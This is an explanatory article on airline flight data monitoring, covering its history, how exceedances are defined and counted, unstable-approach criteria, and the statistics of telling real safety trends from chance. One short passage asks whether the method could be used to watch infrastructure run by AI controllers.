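# Airline flight data monitoring as a model for watching AI-controlled infrastructure

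## Why do airlines study flights on which nothing went wrong?

Flight data monitoring is the routine analysis of data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. An airline collects the recordings every few days or weeks and runs them through software that flags exceedances, which are moments when a speed, descent rate or bank angle crossed a limit the airline had set in advance. Analysts check the exceedances, count them and follow the counts from month to month, hoping to notice a shrinking safety margin before it is gone. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, calls the practice "flight data analysis" in *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), and the American name is flight operational quality assurance, or FOQA.

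Airlines study uneventful flights because accidents have become too rare to guide their safety work. According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), scheduled US carriers had 0.313 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2003. US investigators define an accident as any event in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft takes substantial damage, so the crashes that make the news are even rarer.

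An airline of thirty-odd aircraft might fly 100,000 hours a year. At the 2003 rate, it could expect one accident in a little over three years, and if accidents happen at random, its chance of a year without one would be about 73%. If a serious problem in its training doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 53%. A safety manager can therefore learn very little from one accident-free year about whether the risk has doubled. She could wait for more years of data, but by then the fleet, the routes and half the crews would be different.

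A precursor is an event that is not an accident but forms part of a path that could lead to one. Precursors are more common than accidents, so airlines count them instead. For example, an aircraft that descends too steeply on its final approach usually lands without trouble, but it could land hard or overrun the runway if the surface is wet or the wind shifts. An airline with tens of thousands of landings a year can record many steep descents without any damage. The Flight Safety Foundation made this case to the US regulator in the early 1990s, when it wrote of "operational irregularities that can foreshadow accidents and incidents".

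GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how one airline used its data to confirm that its crews exceeded the descent-rate limit far more often on the approach to one runway than elsewhere. The airline concluded that air traffic control had set the approach too high, which forced pilots to descend steeply at the end. It took the figures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and the approach changed. At another airline, crews exceeded limits more often when they flew visually than when they flew on instruments, and the training managers began to rethink how much of the syllabus to give each.

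Pilots could have reported that steep approach, and at some airports they had reported similar ones, but the recordings showed how large the problem was. GAO draws the same contrast for hard landings. Before monitoring, an airline generally relied on the pilot to judge whether a landing had been hard enough to call for maintenance, whereas the recorder measures the force. These are the airlines' own accounts, though, and they show problems found and corrected. It is much harder to establish whether an accident would otherwise have followed.

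### Two recorders

An airliner can carry two kinds of recorder, which differ mainly in purpose. The flight data recorder, or "black box", is for accident investigators. Its sealed container can withstand impact, fire and submersion, and the models GAO described in 1997 kept only about the last 25 hours of flight. They were poorly suited to routine analysis because frequent downloads wore out the mechanism (newer solid-state models do not have this problem) and they might not record enough parameters. A parameter is a single measured item, such as altitude or the position of the landing gear. US rules at the time required existing transport aircraft to record 16 to 29 parameters, and a rule issued that year was to require 88 for newly built ones.

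The quick access recorder takes its data from the same acquisition unit but is not designed to survive a crash. In the 1990s it wrote to a removable optical disk or memory card that held 100 to 200 hours of flight data. Mechanics swapped the disk or card during servicing, every 3 to 20 days, and sent it to a central office. Many aircraft now send the data over a wireless link.

Recording capacity has grown a good deal. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the regulator's guidance to airlines, describes quick access recorders that sometimes handle more than 2,000 parameters, at much higher sampling rates than the crash-protected recorder. Even at one reading a second, which the guidance treats as normal for most parameters, 2,000 parameters produce over 14 million values on a two-hour flight. They include airspeed, heading, throttle settings, engine temperatures and control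 positions. The data can show that a pilot descended at 1,400 feet per minute, but the airline has to ask the pilot to find out why.

### How monitoring spread

In 1958, the US Civil Aeronautics Administration made flight data recorders mandatory. The first recorders captured time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. That was enough to help reconstruct a crash, and within a few years some airlines were also studying recordings of flights that had landed safely. GAO dates the British Airways program to 1962 and says that its first purpose was to validate airworthiness criteria, which meant learning about the aircraft more than about how it was flown. TAP Air Portugal was another pioneer of the early 1960s. In the late 1960s, the American carrier Trans World Airlines began to look at a few measurements from approaches and landings whenever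 a recorder came in for maintenance. All Nippon Airways started in 1974. Japan Airlines put a printer in the cockpit so that pilots could monitor their own performance.

Despite that early start at Trans World, U.S. airlines were late to adopt full programs. In 1991 the FAA commissioned a study from the Flight Safety Foundation, which coined the American name for them and recommended a voluntary trial. The trial began in July 1995 with a budget of $5.5 million over three years. The FAA bought quick access recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines, United, US Airways and Continental, and Alaska Airlines built a smaller program with equipment from another FAA project. By August 1997 United had equipped 52 aircraft and collected data from more than 25,000 flights. About 33 foreign airlines were already doing the same kind of work, at least eight of them for over 25 years.

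The American delay was due partly to money, but more to fear that the data would be used for other purposes, such as disciplining pilots or suing airlines. The manager of the FAA trial also argued against making monitoring compulsory. His program believed a mandate would stifle innovation, meet resistance from airlines and pilots, and lead to minimal compliance. So the FAA used persuasion and subsidies instead. Its 2004 guidance, which the FAA still listed as active in 2026, explains how an airline can build a program and describes the value of doing so as "the early identification of adverse safety trends". US operators do not have to have a program, but an operator that wants protection from enforcement action based on its own data must get the FAA to approve its program.

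Most of the world made flight data monitoring mandatory for larger aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards for air transport, made it a standard from 1 January 2005 for operators of aircraft with a certificated take-off weight above 27,000 kilograms, a category that includes ordinary single-aisle airliners. Member states that do not comply must formally declare the difference. European authorities adopted a matching requirement in June 2004. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, describes monitoring as mandatory for operators of certain aircraft and optional for the rest.

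The number of airlines with monitoring programs has grown under both arrangements. A Flight Safety Foundation study in the early 1990s found roughly 25 airlines with something like a monitoring program. By September 2002, a British count had about 70 programs in full operation and another 50 on the way. For the United States alone, the FAA's latest paperwork filing, *Supporting Statement A* (2026), lists 57 operators with a program and 4 more waiting for approval. The FAA expects 69 operators to have one within three years.

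### Slow change, and why insiders miss it

Monitoring can find badly placed approaches, which is useful but fairly ordinary quality control. The larger hope is that it can also reveal when an organisation is sliding toward an accident without knowing it. Two ideas from safety research describe how this happens.

In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, describes "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He was trying to explain why two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. Snook concluded that people had behaved much as organisational theory would predict. The human-factors consultant Bob Baron gives a more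 ordinary example from an airline that had proper procedures for handing work from one shift to the next. Nobody used them, and slack handovers had become the norm. After an accident the airline went straight back to the written procedure, but Baron warns that organisations which do this will drift away from it again over time.

The other idea supplies a mechanism. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond one, the company fails economically, and beyond another, the workload becomes more than staff will accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which control may be lost irreversibly. People try small variations in how they do their jobs. These variations alone would have no overall direction, but managers press for lower cost and staff look for less effort, and both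 pressures move behaviour toward the safety boundary. Rasmussen called the result a systematic migration. A safety campaign can counter it, but only for as long as somebody keeps the campaign going.

People working in a hazardous system often don't notice that it is getting closer to an accident. Rasmussen's explanation is that such systems have several layers of defence, so when one gives way, the others hold and nothing visibly goes wrong at first. A crew that skips a check still arrives on time, which gives the next crew one more reason to think the check unnecessary. How close anyone is to an accident also depends on what people in other departments have done to their own layers. Rasmussen applied this explanation to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment weight, trucks came aboard with excess loads, there were too many passengers, and operations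 managers moved the ship to a different route and pushed to save time. Each decision was part of someone's normal work, and none of the people making them was in a position to see their combined effect.

Comparing practice with the rulebook reveals little about whether an organisation has moved closer to disaster. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear control rooms, which is why civil servants can stage a strike by working to rule. If departures from procedure are that common, finding one is weak evidence of growing danger. Staff are more likely to compare today with last month, and that comparison always misses a change that is slow enough.

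Rasmussen drew on investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, an approach that misses organisations that drifted just as far without harm, or that noticed and turned back. A later simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, put the same pressures into a computer model and found the same drift toward the boundary. This shows that the account is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. Finding out how often airlines do requires data.

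Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. Flight data monitoring makes a modest attempt at this by setting thresholds in software. If an airline sets a descent limit of 1,000 feet per minute on approach, that limit stays the same even if many crews grow comfortable descending faster, unless someone edits the software. The data also let analysts compare one flight with the whole fleet. CASA gives the example of a tail scrape on landing. The flight may be an isolated case, or it may differ only slightly from hundreds of others in which the tail happened not to touch the runway. In the second case, the problem lies in how the airline trains its pilots or tells them to fly.

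However, a flight recorder doesn't measure a slack shift handover, and most of what went wrong at Zeebrugge happened in offices and on the quayside. Drift shows up in flight data only if it changes how the aircraft fly and someone has chosen to measure that change. It is therefore unclear whether tracking exceedances over time catches the kind of slow change that Snook and Rasmussen had in mind. The midair collision over the Potomac in January 2025 makes this question pressing, because US airlines had by then been pooling their monitoring data for years in a shared program called ASIAS.

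Would the method also work for power, cooling or water plants run by AI controllers? These controllers are software that has learned how to operate the equipment and adjusts it without waiting for a person. Such plants already produce the recordings the method needs. They have no crew trying to save effort, but their owners still want lower costs, and Rasmussen's cost pressure would affect every adjustment made by a controller trained to cut energy use.

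## How does recorded data become an exceedance?

A quick access recorder produces a long string of binary digits, with no dangerous moments marked. To find an exceedance, the airline must retrieve the string, turn it into speeds and heights, work out which part of the flight each reading belongs to, and test the readings against limits. An analyst then checks what the software flags. Each step involves choices and can go wrong, so the number of exceedances an airline counts depends on its software and analysts as well as its pilots.

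### From digits to knots

Retrieving the data from the aircraft is mostly a matter of logistics. The FAA advises airlines to track each memory card that mechanics remove, because losing a card means losing the data from its flights. CASA describes systems that need no card because they analyse the data in the air and send the results down by satellite. Missing recordings can distort the exceedance rate, which is the number of exceedances divided by the number of flights. If an airline flew 10,000 flights, lost a tenth of the recordings and still divided by 10,000, its rate would be a tenth too low.

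The software decodes the recording with a data map, called a logical frame layout, which gives the position of every parameter in the string. Suppose the map says that a group of bits holds the airspeed in quarter-knots, so that 620 means 155 knots. If an equipment upgrade changes the unit to half-knots and nobody updates the map, the recorder will store 155 knots as 310, and the software will read it as 77.5 knots. Anyone would notice an error that large, but a small one could go undetected for months. The FAA lists altered maps and missed software updates alongside faulty sensors as causes of bad data. Keeping the maps correct is harder in a mixed fleet, since different aircraft may need different maps.

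Some of the most useful parameters have no sensor, so software has to calculate them. An altimeter gives roughly the height above sea level, but a limit on approach speed depends on height above the runway. The software runs after the flight, so it can take the altitude at touchdown as zero and work backwards along the approach.

The reference speed for landing, or Vref, may also have to be calculated, because some aircraft do not record it reliably. An aircraft's landing charts give Vref for each weight and flap setting. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from Data4Safety, a European data-sharing program that the EU's aviation safety agency coordinates, explains how to estimate it from a table. The aircraft in its example, at 60 tonnes, has a Vref of 135 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees and 142 knots with the flaps at 30. If the flap position is missing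 too, the guide suggests assuming a constant setting such as 40 degrees, which would make the estimate seven knots too low if the crew had landed with the flaps at 30.

Even perfect decoding cannot recover data the aircraft did not record. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, warns in *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* that the recorder may take a value from a different source than the pilots' instrument does, and may sample too slowly to capture what happened. At one reading a second, the recorder can miss a sharp jolt at touchdown that falls between readings.

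Next, the software divides the flight into phases, such as taxi, takeoff, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing. The phases matter because 250 knots is normal in the descent but alarming just above a runway. The software can identify them from the recorded height, engine power and position of a switch that shows whether the aircraft is on the ground. The FAA's sample definitions don't depend on these labels, though, because each one includes enough conditions to pick out the right part of the flight. For example, the check for a nose held too high on landing covers the period from 6 seconds before touchdown to 15 seconds after it.

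### What a definition contains

Aviation guidance uses the term "event definition" for the rule that identifies an exceedance. A full definition specifies a parameter, a threshold, a minimum duration, a phase of flight and any further conditions. The FAA's sample list has about sixty events, most with an "x" where the airline must put its own number.

A few definitions are simple limits, such as an engine temperature that should never occur. Most combine several conditions, according to CASA. The FAA's list includes an event for landings that air traffic control called off. No parameter records what a controller said, so the software infers the instruction from a go-around (an abandoned landing, in which the aircraft climbs away) that happened even though speed and alignment were within limits. This inference will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the pilots themselves spotted a vehicle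 on the runway.

Excess speed on approach is an example of how the parts work together. It matters because the brakes have to absorb the aircraft's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that lands at 155 knots instead of 135 has about 32% more kinetic energy. An airline could define the event as follows, using the 20-knot margin and three-second minimum from Data4Safety.

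| Part of the definition | Excess approach speed |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Airspeed, compared with Vref |
| Threshold | Vref + 20 knots |
| Minimum duration | 3 seconds without a break |
| Phase | Approach |
| Conditions | Airborne, between 1,000 and 50 feet above touchdown |

In a hypothetical flight, the 60-tonne aircraft has its flaps at 40 degrees. Vref is 135 knots, so the threshold is 155 knots. The recorder stores the speed once a second.

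| Second | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Seconds above 155 knots so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 151 | – |
| 2 | 628 | 153 | – |
| 3 | 616 | 158 | 0 |
| 4 | 604 | 154 | – |
| 5 | 592 | 152 | – |
| 6 | 580 | 154 | – |
| 7 | 568 | 156 | 0 |
| 8 | 556 | 158 | 1 |
| 9 | 544 | 159 | 2 |
| 10 | 532 | 157 | 3 |

At second 3 a gust pushes the airspeed to 158 knots, but by the next reading it has fallen back below the threshold. The definition requires three seconds, so this doesn't count. At second 7 the speed rises above 155 knots again and stays there. By second 10 it has been high for three seconds, so the software logs the four high readings as one exceedance. It would normally also save details such as the peak of 159 knots and the height at which the excess began.

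A monitoring program also has to define how it counts "three seconds." The table measures time from the first high reading, so it takes four readings to reach three seconds. Another program might accept three high readings in a row. Both methods would give the same result for this flight, but not for one whose speed dropped at second 10.

### Grading and checking

Most airlines also want to know how bad an exceedance was, so they set two or more thresholds for it. In the FAA's example, the software flags any bank angle above 45 degrees and puts the flight in a more serious class at 60. The airline might count the milder cases and follow the trend. For a serious one, it might ask the gatekeeper, the trusted person who can link a flight to its crew, to contact the pilots. For approach speed, Data4Safety sets its higher limit at Vref + 35 knots. The invented flight peaked at Vref + 24, so it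 stays in the lower class.

Height can also affect the grade. The FAA suggests splitting the approach-speed event into bands at 1,000, 500 and 50 feet. A crew flying 20 knots too fast has about a minute to slow down at 900 feet but a few seconds at 100 feet.

An analyst then reviews the software's findings for two kinds of mistake. The first is bad data. If the airspeed jumps by 40 knots between two readings while everything else stays steady, a sensor or the decoding probably caused the error. The FAA recommends checking doubtful readings against the crash-protected recorder or against what people saw in the cockpit.

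The other mistake is harder for software to catch, because the event is false even though the data are correct. Many runways have a localizer, a radio beam that marks the line of the runway. On a sidestep approach, the crew follows the beam for one runway and then moves across to land on a parallel one. The recording shows a large deviation from the beam, which meets the event's definition, but the crew left the beam intentionally. The analyst should mark the event invalid and keep it out of the statistics.

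The invented exceedance could fail this review too. Suppose the flap position was missing and the software assumed 40 degrees, but the crew landed with 30. Vref was then 142 knots and the threshold should have been 162. The aircraft never flew faster than 159, so there was no exceedance.

Analysts review the flights that the software flagged, so they can remove false exceedances but rarely find real ones that it missed. A sensor that reads five knots low, for example, produces no suspicious events for them to examine. Finding such errors requires testing the recordings themselves, including those from flights with no exceedances. The FAA warns that this validation usually takes much longer than airlines expect, and estimates three to six months between the first recordings and the official start of a program.

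The review also has a time limit. Under the FAA's model plan, the airline has seven business days to finish its preliminary check. It then permanently removes the details needed to ask the crew what happened. The crew's account can be important. *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), a guide from EOFDM, a voluntary European forum of monitoring specialists, advises against drawing conclusions from flight data alone because they omit factors such as distractions, workload and nearby traffic.

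### Where the limits come from

Some thresholds come from the aircraft, such as the manufacturer's maximum speed for each flap position or the pitch angle at which the tail will touch the runway. Others come from regulations, such as the US limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet. Both kinds are fairly easy to defend because they come from outside the monitoring program.

More thresholds come from company procedures. If an airline tells its crews to have the landing gear and flaps set by 500 feet, the software can check whether they did. Two airlines with the same aircraft may therefore have different thresholds and different exceedance rates, even if their pilots fly identically.

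An airline can also derive a threshold from its past flights. Data4Safety does so for engine power on approach, where no single figure suits every engine. For each combination of aircraft and engine, it collects the fan speeds from past approaches and sets the limit at the 1st percentile, the value below which the lowest 1% fall. The software flags an approach if the fan speed stays below that limit for ten seconds. Data4Safety reports that this was more accurate than applying one limit, such as 30% or 35% of full fan speed, to every engine.

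A percentile shows what is unusual for the fleet, which may not be the same as what is unsafe. It can also hide drift. If the airline recalculates the limit every year and its crews gradually use less power, the limit will move down with them, and about 1% of readings will always fall below it. To catch slow change, the airline has to keep using the limit from a fixed date or compare each new limit with the old one.

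Any threshold can be set too close to normal flying. The FAA gives a descent limit of 1,000 feet per minute as an example, but Data4Safety found that a limit at about this level, with a minimum duration of three seconds, produced many false positives. An ordinary approach follows a three-degree slope, which at a ground speed of 140 knots means descending at about 740 feet per minute. On a 3.5-degree slope at 160 knots, the rate is about 990, so a slight disturbance could push a correctly flown approach over the limit. Data4Safety settled on 1,200 feet per minute for five seconds, with a more serious grade at 1,500 for three seconds.

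These looser limits give the analysts fewer false events, but a crew could now descend at 1,150 feet per minute all the way down without being counted. There is also no independent list of truly dangerous approaches to check the limits against. The program refined its criteria over several rounds by discussing the results with experts, so the limits depend on the experts' judgement.

The invented trace shows how much the number of exceedances can depend on the limit and the minimum duration, even when the flying is the same. With a limit of 155 knots and a three-second minimum, the trace contains one exceedance. Raising the limit to 160 leaves none. If the airline keeps 155 but drops the minimum duration, there are two, because the gust counts too. Lowering the limit to 150 produces one long exceedance, because the speed stays above 150 throughout and the peaks are no longer separate.

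CASA gives another reason to leave a buffer between normal procedure and the threshold. If the limits are too tight, pilots may fly to satisfy the monitoring software instead of following the airline's procedures, which CASA warns would harm safety. For example, a pilot anxious about a speed exceedance might avoid one by cutting the power late in the approach, even when it would be safer to leave it alone.

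Exceedance rates from before and after a threshold change also can't be compared directly. If an airline raises its speed threshold in June and the exceedance rate halves in July, the graph will seem to show a large improvement. The FAA cautions against trends that mix old and new definitions and asks airlines to document every change. Oman CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist* (2026) similarly calls for documented approval of threshold changes and a periodic review of whether thresholds still match current procedures. The cleanest solution is to apply the new definition to the old recordings and redraw the whole graph. That works only if the airline has kept the recordings, and the FAA notes that some airlines choose to keep only a small portion.

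### Unstable approaches

Some dangers show up only when several measurements are considered together. An aircraft is on an unstable approach when it nears the runway too high, too fast, out of line or not properly set up to land. Airlines watch closely for unstable approaches because they contribute to accidents during approach and landing (Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation*). The usual remedy is to go around and try again.

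Airlines broadly agree on what an unstable approach is but use different parameters and limits to detect one, so their counts may not be comparable. Data4Safety's definition was designed to work for many operators. It applies twelve criteria during the last 1,000 feet, each within its own range of heights.

| Criterion | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| High airspeed | Vref + 20 knots, 3 s | Vref + 35 knots, 3 s |
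| Low airspeed | Vref − 5 knots, 3 s | Vref − 10 knots, 3 s |
| Fast descent | 1,200 feet per minute, 5 s | 1,500 feet per minute, 3 s |
| Low engine power | 1st percentile for that aircraft and engine, 10 s | – |
| Nose too high or too low | Above 10° or below −3°, 3 s | Above 15° or below −10°, 3 s |
| Bank angle | 15° either way, 3 s | 30° either way, 3 s |
| Above the glide path | 1 dot, 5 s | 2 dots, 5 s |
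| Below the glide path | 1 dot, 5 s | 2 dots, 5 s |
| Left or right of the runway line | 1 dot, 5 s | 1.5 dots, 5 s |
| Late flaps | Any change of more than 2° or one notch | – |
| Late landing gear | Still moving or not down | – |
| Terrain warning | Any alert in three of the system's modes | – |

The glide path is the radio beam that slopes down to the runway, and dots are the marks on the pilots' display that show how far the aircraft has strayed from a beam.

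An approach counts as unstable if it triggers at least three different criteria above 500 feet, or any one below 500 feet. The invented flight triggered only the speed criterion, between 568 and 532 feet, so its approach was not unstable. If it had stayed above 155 knots for a few more seconds, the excess would have continued below 500 feet and made the approach unstable.

Severity works in a similar way. Above 500 feet, crossing the lower limit gives level 1 and crossing the higher limit gives level 2A. Below 500 feet, the same crossings give levels 2B and 3. If a criterion has only one limit, crossing it gives level 2A above 500 feet and level 3 below. The approach as a whole gets the highest level reached on any criterion.

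A single mistake is often enough to meet the three required criteria. Suppose that a crew starts down late. The aircraft is above the glide path, so the pilots descend faster and the speed builds up. They then pull the engines back to idle to slow down. At 800 feet the aircraft could be high, descending fast, flying fast and low on power, all because of the late descent. The combined definition is therefore good at finding aircraft with too much height and speed to lose before the runway. However, an approach that meets four criteria is not necessarily four times as bad as one that meets only one.

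Data4Safety tested the consistency of its definition on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. The test gives some assurance that the software works sensibly across a large and varied fleet, but it does not show how much more likely an accident is after an approach that the software classifies as unstable. The program validated the definition only on jets above 27,000 kilograms and encourages airlines to try other limits that suit their fleets better.

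### Measuring every flight

An exceedance is a yes-or-no result. If the limit is Vref + 20 knots, approaches flown at Vref + 5 and Vref + 19 both count as no exceedance. Airlines can keep more of this information with routine measurements, which store a chosen value from every flight, such as the airspeed at 500 feet or the greatest descent rate below 2,000 feet, whether or not it crossed a limit. An airline can then compare the average of that descent rate between airports and aircraft types, which helps show whether a problem is specific to an airport or an aircraft type.

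Routine measurements can reveal a whole fleet moving toward a limit before exceedances become common. For example, an invented airline flies 2,000 approaches a month and records the airspeed of each one at 500 feet. The speeds follow a bell curve with an average of Vref + 8 knots and a standard deviation of 3 knots, so about two-thirds of approaches fall between Vref + 5 and Vref + 11. For simplicity, any reading above Vref + 20 counts as an exceedance. That threshold is four standard deviations above the average, so the airline can expect about one exceedance every 16 months.

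Now suppose that the crews gradually get into the habit of flying 1.5 knots faster. An eighth of the margin between the average flight and the limit has gone. The expected number of exceedances rises more than sevenfold, but only to about one every two months, and the chance of a month with none at all is still 63%. A safety manager looking at the monthly count would probably see zero before the change and zero after it. The average of 2,000 measurements, by contrast, is normally accurate to about 0.07 knots. A shift of 1.5 knots would stand out in the first month. (How to tell a real shift from chance is a question of statistics and comes later.)

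A year of exceedances would probably show the same change, since the yearly total would rise from about one to five or six. But the same rise could come from every crew flying slightly faster or from a handful flying much faster, and the airline would need to respond differently to each. Only the full set of measurements can show whether the whole curve has moved. Real speeds probably don't follow a bell curve this closely. Wind shear and late runway changes produce more extreme flights than the curve predicts, so a real airline would have more exceedances than this one, and most of them would reveal little about how its ordinary flights were changing.

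Stored measurements also let an airline reconsider a limit. EOFDM's definitions allow analysts to find events by applying a threshold to measurements the software has already extracted, so the airline can count how many of last year's flights would have crossed a new limit. But a single stored value captures little of an approach. If the airline kept only the highest speed from each flight, a gust that briefly pushed the speed to 158 knots would look almost the same as a long stretch of high speed that peaked at 159, and analysts would need the original recording to tell them apart.

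But averages can hide a few unusually fast approaches. If five of the 2,000 approaches in a month were each 20 knots faster than before, the average would rise by only 0.05 knots, less than its normal month-to-month variation. The exceedance count would show those five flights immediately.

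## When does a change in the exceedance rate mean something?

Suppose an airline counts 20 fast approaches in March and 24 in April. Its crews may be getting careless, or it may have flown more. The rise may also be chance, because counts of rare events vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. If the airline reacts to every rise, it will retrain crews who were flying well, but if it waits until it is certain, it may wait for years.

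### What to divide by

An exceedance rate divides the number of exceedances by exposure, the amount of flying in which one could have happened. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, shows why exposure matters with the example of altitude busts, which are flights that stray from their assigned altitude. Air traffic control records three in July and six in August, but August has twice as many aircraft movements. The manual mistakenly concludes that the rate has gone down. The rate is unchanged, but the example still shows that a doubled count can be harmless.

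The denominator has to suit the event. A flight normally has one approach however long it lasts, so fast approaches should be divided by flights. An engine can overheat at any point in a flight, so hours make more sense for overheating. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *2008 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report*, the business jets in one shared monitoring program made 6,621 flights totaling 13,814 hours, or about 2.1 hours each. If their operators switched to flights twice as long, the number of fast approaches per hour would halve, even though each approach was just as likely to be fast.

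The program also has to decide which flights count. The same business-jet program includes only non-test flights with both the takeoff and the landing in the data, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2009 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report*. EOFDM's *Key Performance Indicators for a Flight Data Monitoring Programme* recommends tracking the flight collection rate, which compares the valid flights in the software with the flights the airline flew. A low collection rate is a sign that recordings are missing. Dividing exceedances by the flights analysed corrects for missing recordings only if the missing flights resemble the rest. If a base with a difficult runway keeps losing its memory cards, the airline's exceedance rate will look lower than it should.

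An airline also has to choose what to count in the numerator. A single late descent can set off several exceedances, so the airline may prefer to count flights with at least one.

### How much chance can do

If a hypothetical fleet flies 10,000 flights a month and each flight has a 0.2% chance of an exceedance, the airline expects an average of 20 exceedances a month. The standard deviation (the typical scatter around that average) is √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5. Even if every crew flies exactly as before, the count will be between 16 and 24 in roughly two months out of three, so a rise from 20 to 24 in a single month is unremarkable.

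A doubling from 20 exceedances a month to 40 is easy to see. Forty is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would produce a month with 40 or more about once in 19,000 months.

Now suppose the true average rises to 24 and stays there. The four extra exceedances a month are less than one standard deviation, so they are unlikely to stand out in any single month. But after n months the accumulated excess is 4n on average, while the standard deviation of the total is only √(20n), because high and low months partly cancel out.

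| Months since the rise | Total expected before the rise | Average total now | Excess | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 48 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 72 | 12 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 240 | 288 | 48 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

After five months, the expected excess reaches two standard deviations, a common informal standard for taking a change seriously. The actual total varies, so it has only about an even chance of reaching 120 by then. A fleet in which nothing had changed would also reach 120 in five months about 3% of the time. If the safety manager wants three standard deviations before she acts, she will wait about a year, plus any delay in collecting the data.

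Small airlines need much longer to detect a change. With 1,000 flights a month and two expected exceedances, the same 20% rise takes 50 months to reach two standard deviations. Kenya Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Management* (2023) suggests that small organisations pool their data, perhaps through an industry association. Pooling data from ten such airlines would bring the time back to five months, but only if all ten had got worse. If just one had, the pooled average would rise from 20 to 20.4 a month and the excess would take 500 months to reach two standard deviations, so that airline would do better to look at its own figures.

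### Drawing the alert lines

A program can largely rely on a control chart to judge whether a change in the rate is meaningful. The chart plots each month's rate against an average and a set of higher alert levels. Programs usually set these levels by adding one, two and three standard deviations to the average of the previous period's rates. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and every rate is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the next year's alert levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

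The first line is so close to the average that chance will often push a month above it, so the rules ask for more than one crossing. In training slides from Singapore's aviation authority, Teo (2015), in *Safety Performance Measurement*, lists three patterns that raise an alert:

- one point above the third line
- two consecutive points above the second line
- three consecutive points above the first line.

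High points in April, July and October that are above only the first line raise no alert because they are not consecutive.

For the invented fleet, the lines are at 24.5, 28.9 and 33.4 exceedances a month. If the true average doubled, the first month's count would have about an 85% chance of being above the top line. If the average rose to 24, it would typically take about a year for any of the three alerts to trigger. The chart is slower than the running total at detecting this smaller rise because it doesn't count months that are only slightly high.

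If the underlying rate did not change, the same rules would raise a false alert about once in 13 years. An airline that kept a separate chart like this for each of the FAA's sixty or so sample events would get one every two or three months.

An alert level is based on the airline's own recent history, so a rate below it is normal for that airline but not necessarily safe. CASA nevertheless describes the level as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable regions, and suggests counting how often an indicator crosses it. ICAO is more careful and treats a crossing as a reason to start an evaluation, which may not lead to action. It also warns that alert levels are most reliable for purely technical systems, such as engines, and less reliable where people are involved. Its standards don't require an alert level for every indicator.

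### When the assumptions fail

The five-month figure assumes that exceedances are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely. Real exceedances often share a cause, such as a windy afternoon at a busy airport. If they came in batches of four, the fleet would still average 20 a month, but the standard deviation would double to about 8.9, and the rise to 24 would take 20 months to reach two standard deviations. A manager who kept the old lines would see a month above the second line about one time in eight, even if nobody flew any differently.

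Calculating the standard deviation from past months, as ICAO does, largely solves this problem because those months include the batches. But it also makes the chart less sensitive in the year after a volatile one. ICAO acknowledges that a more volatile history usually gives a "more generous" alert level.

In Teo's worked example, which tracks incidents across all of a country's airlines, one bad month kept a later rise from triggering an alert. The first year's average was 0.16 incidents per 1,000 flight hours, and the alert lines for the second year were at 0.23, 0.29 and 0.35. The rate then climbed from 0.17 in January to 0.27 in May, about two-thirds above the old average. This triggered no alert, because only April and May were above the first line and neither was above the second. The bad month, a February in the first year with a rate of 0.31, had widened the gaps between the lines.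 Without it, the first line would have been at about 0.20, and March, April and May would all have been above it, enough in a row for an alert.

The other assumption is that the airline knows its true baseline, when it has only an estimate from a limited number of months. If the invented fleet's average comes from one year of data, that average has a standard deviation of about 1.3 exceedances a month. A manager who allows for this has to wait nearly nine months instead of five. ICAO's example uses four yearly rates, which are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to give a reliable standard deviation. A textbook chapter on control charts, *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, advises that one common set of alert rules works best with 20 to 30 points. With fewer points the rules miss more real changes, and with more they produce more false alarms. A monthly chart that restarts every January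 has at most 12 points.

For very rare events, the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual* suggests plotting yearly figures instead of quarterly ones and using a larger denominator, such as 100,000 movements. This makes the chart easier to read, but the airline has to wait a year for each new point, and the larger denominator only changes the units.

### Real changes with the wrong explanation

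The exceedance rate can rise by more than chance would explain even if crews haven't changed how they fly. The easiest cause to deal with is a changed threshold or new software. The airline can recalculate past rates from its stored recordings. If it no longer has them, it can run the old and new definitions side by side for a few months and then start a new baseline. New aircraft can also raise the rate if they take more readings per second and so detect hard landings that older aircraft missed.

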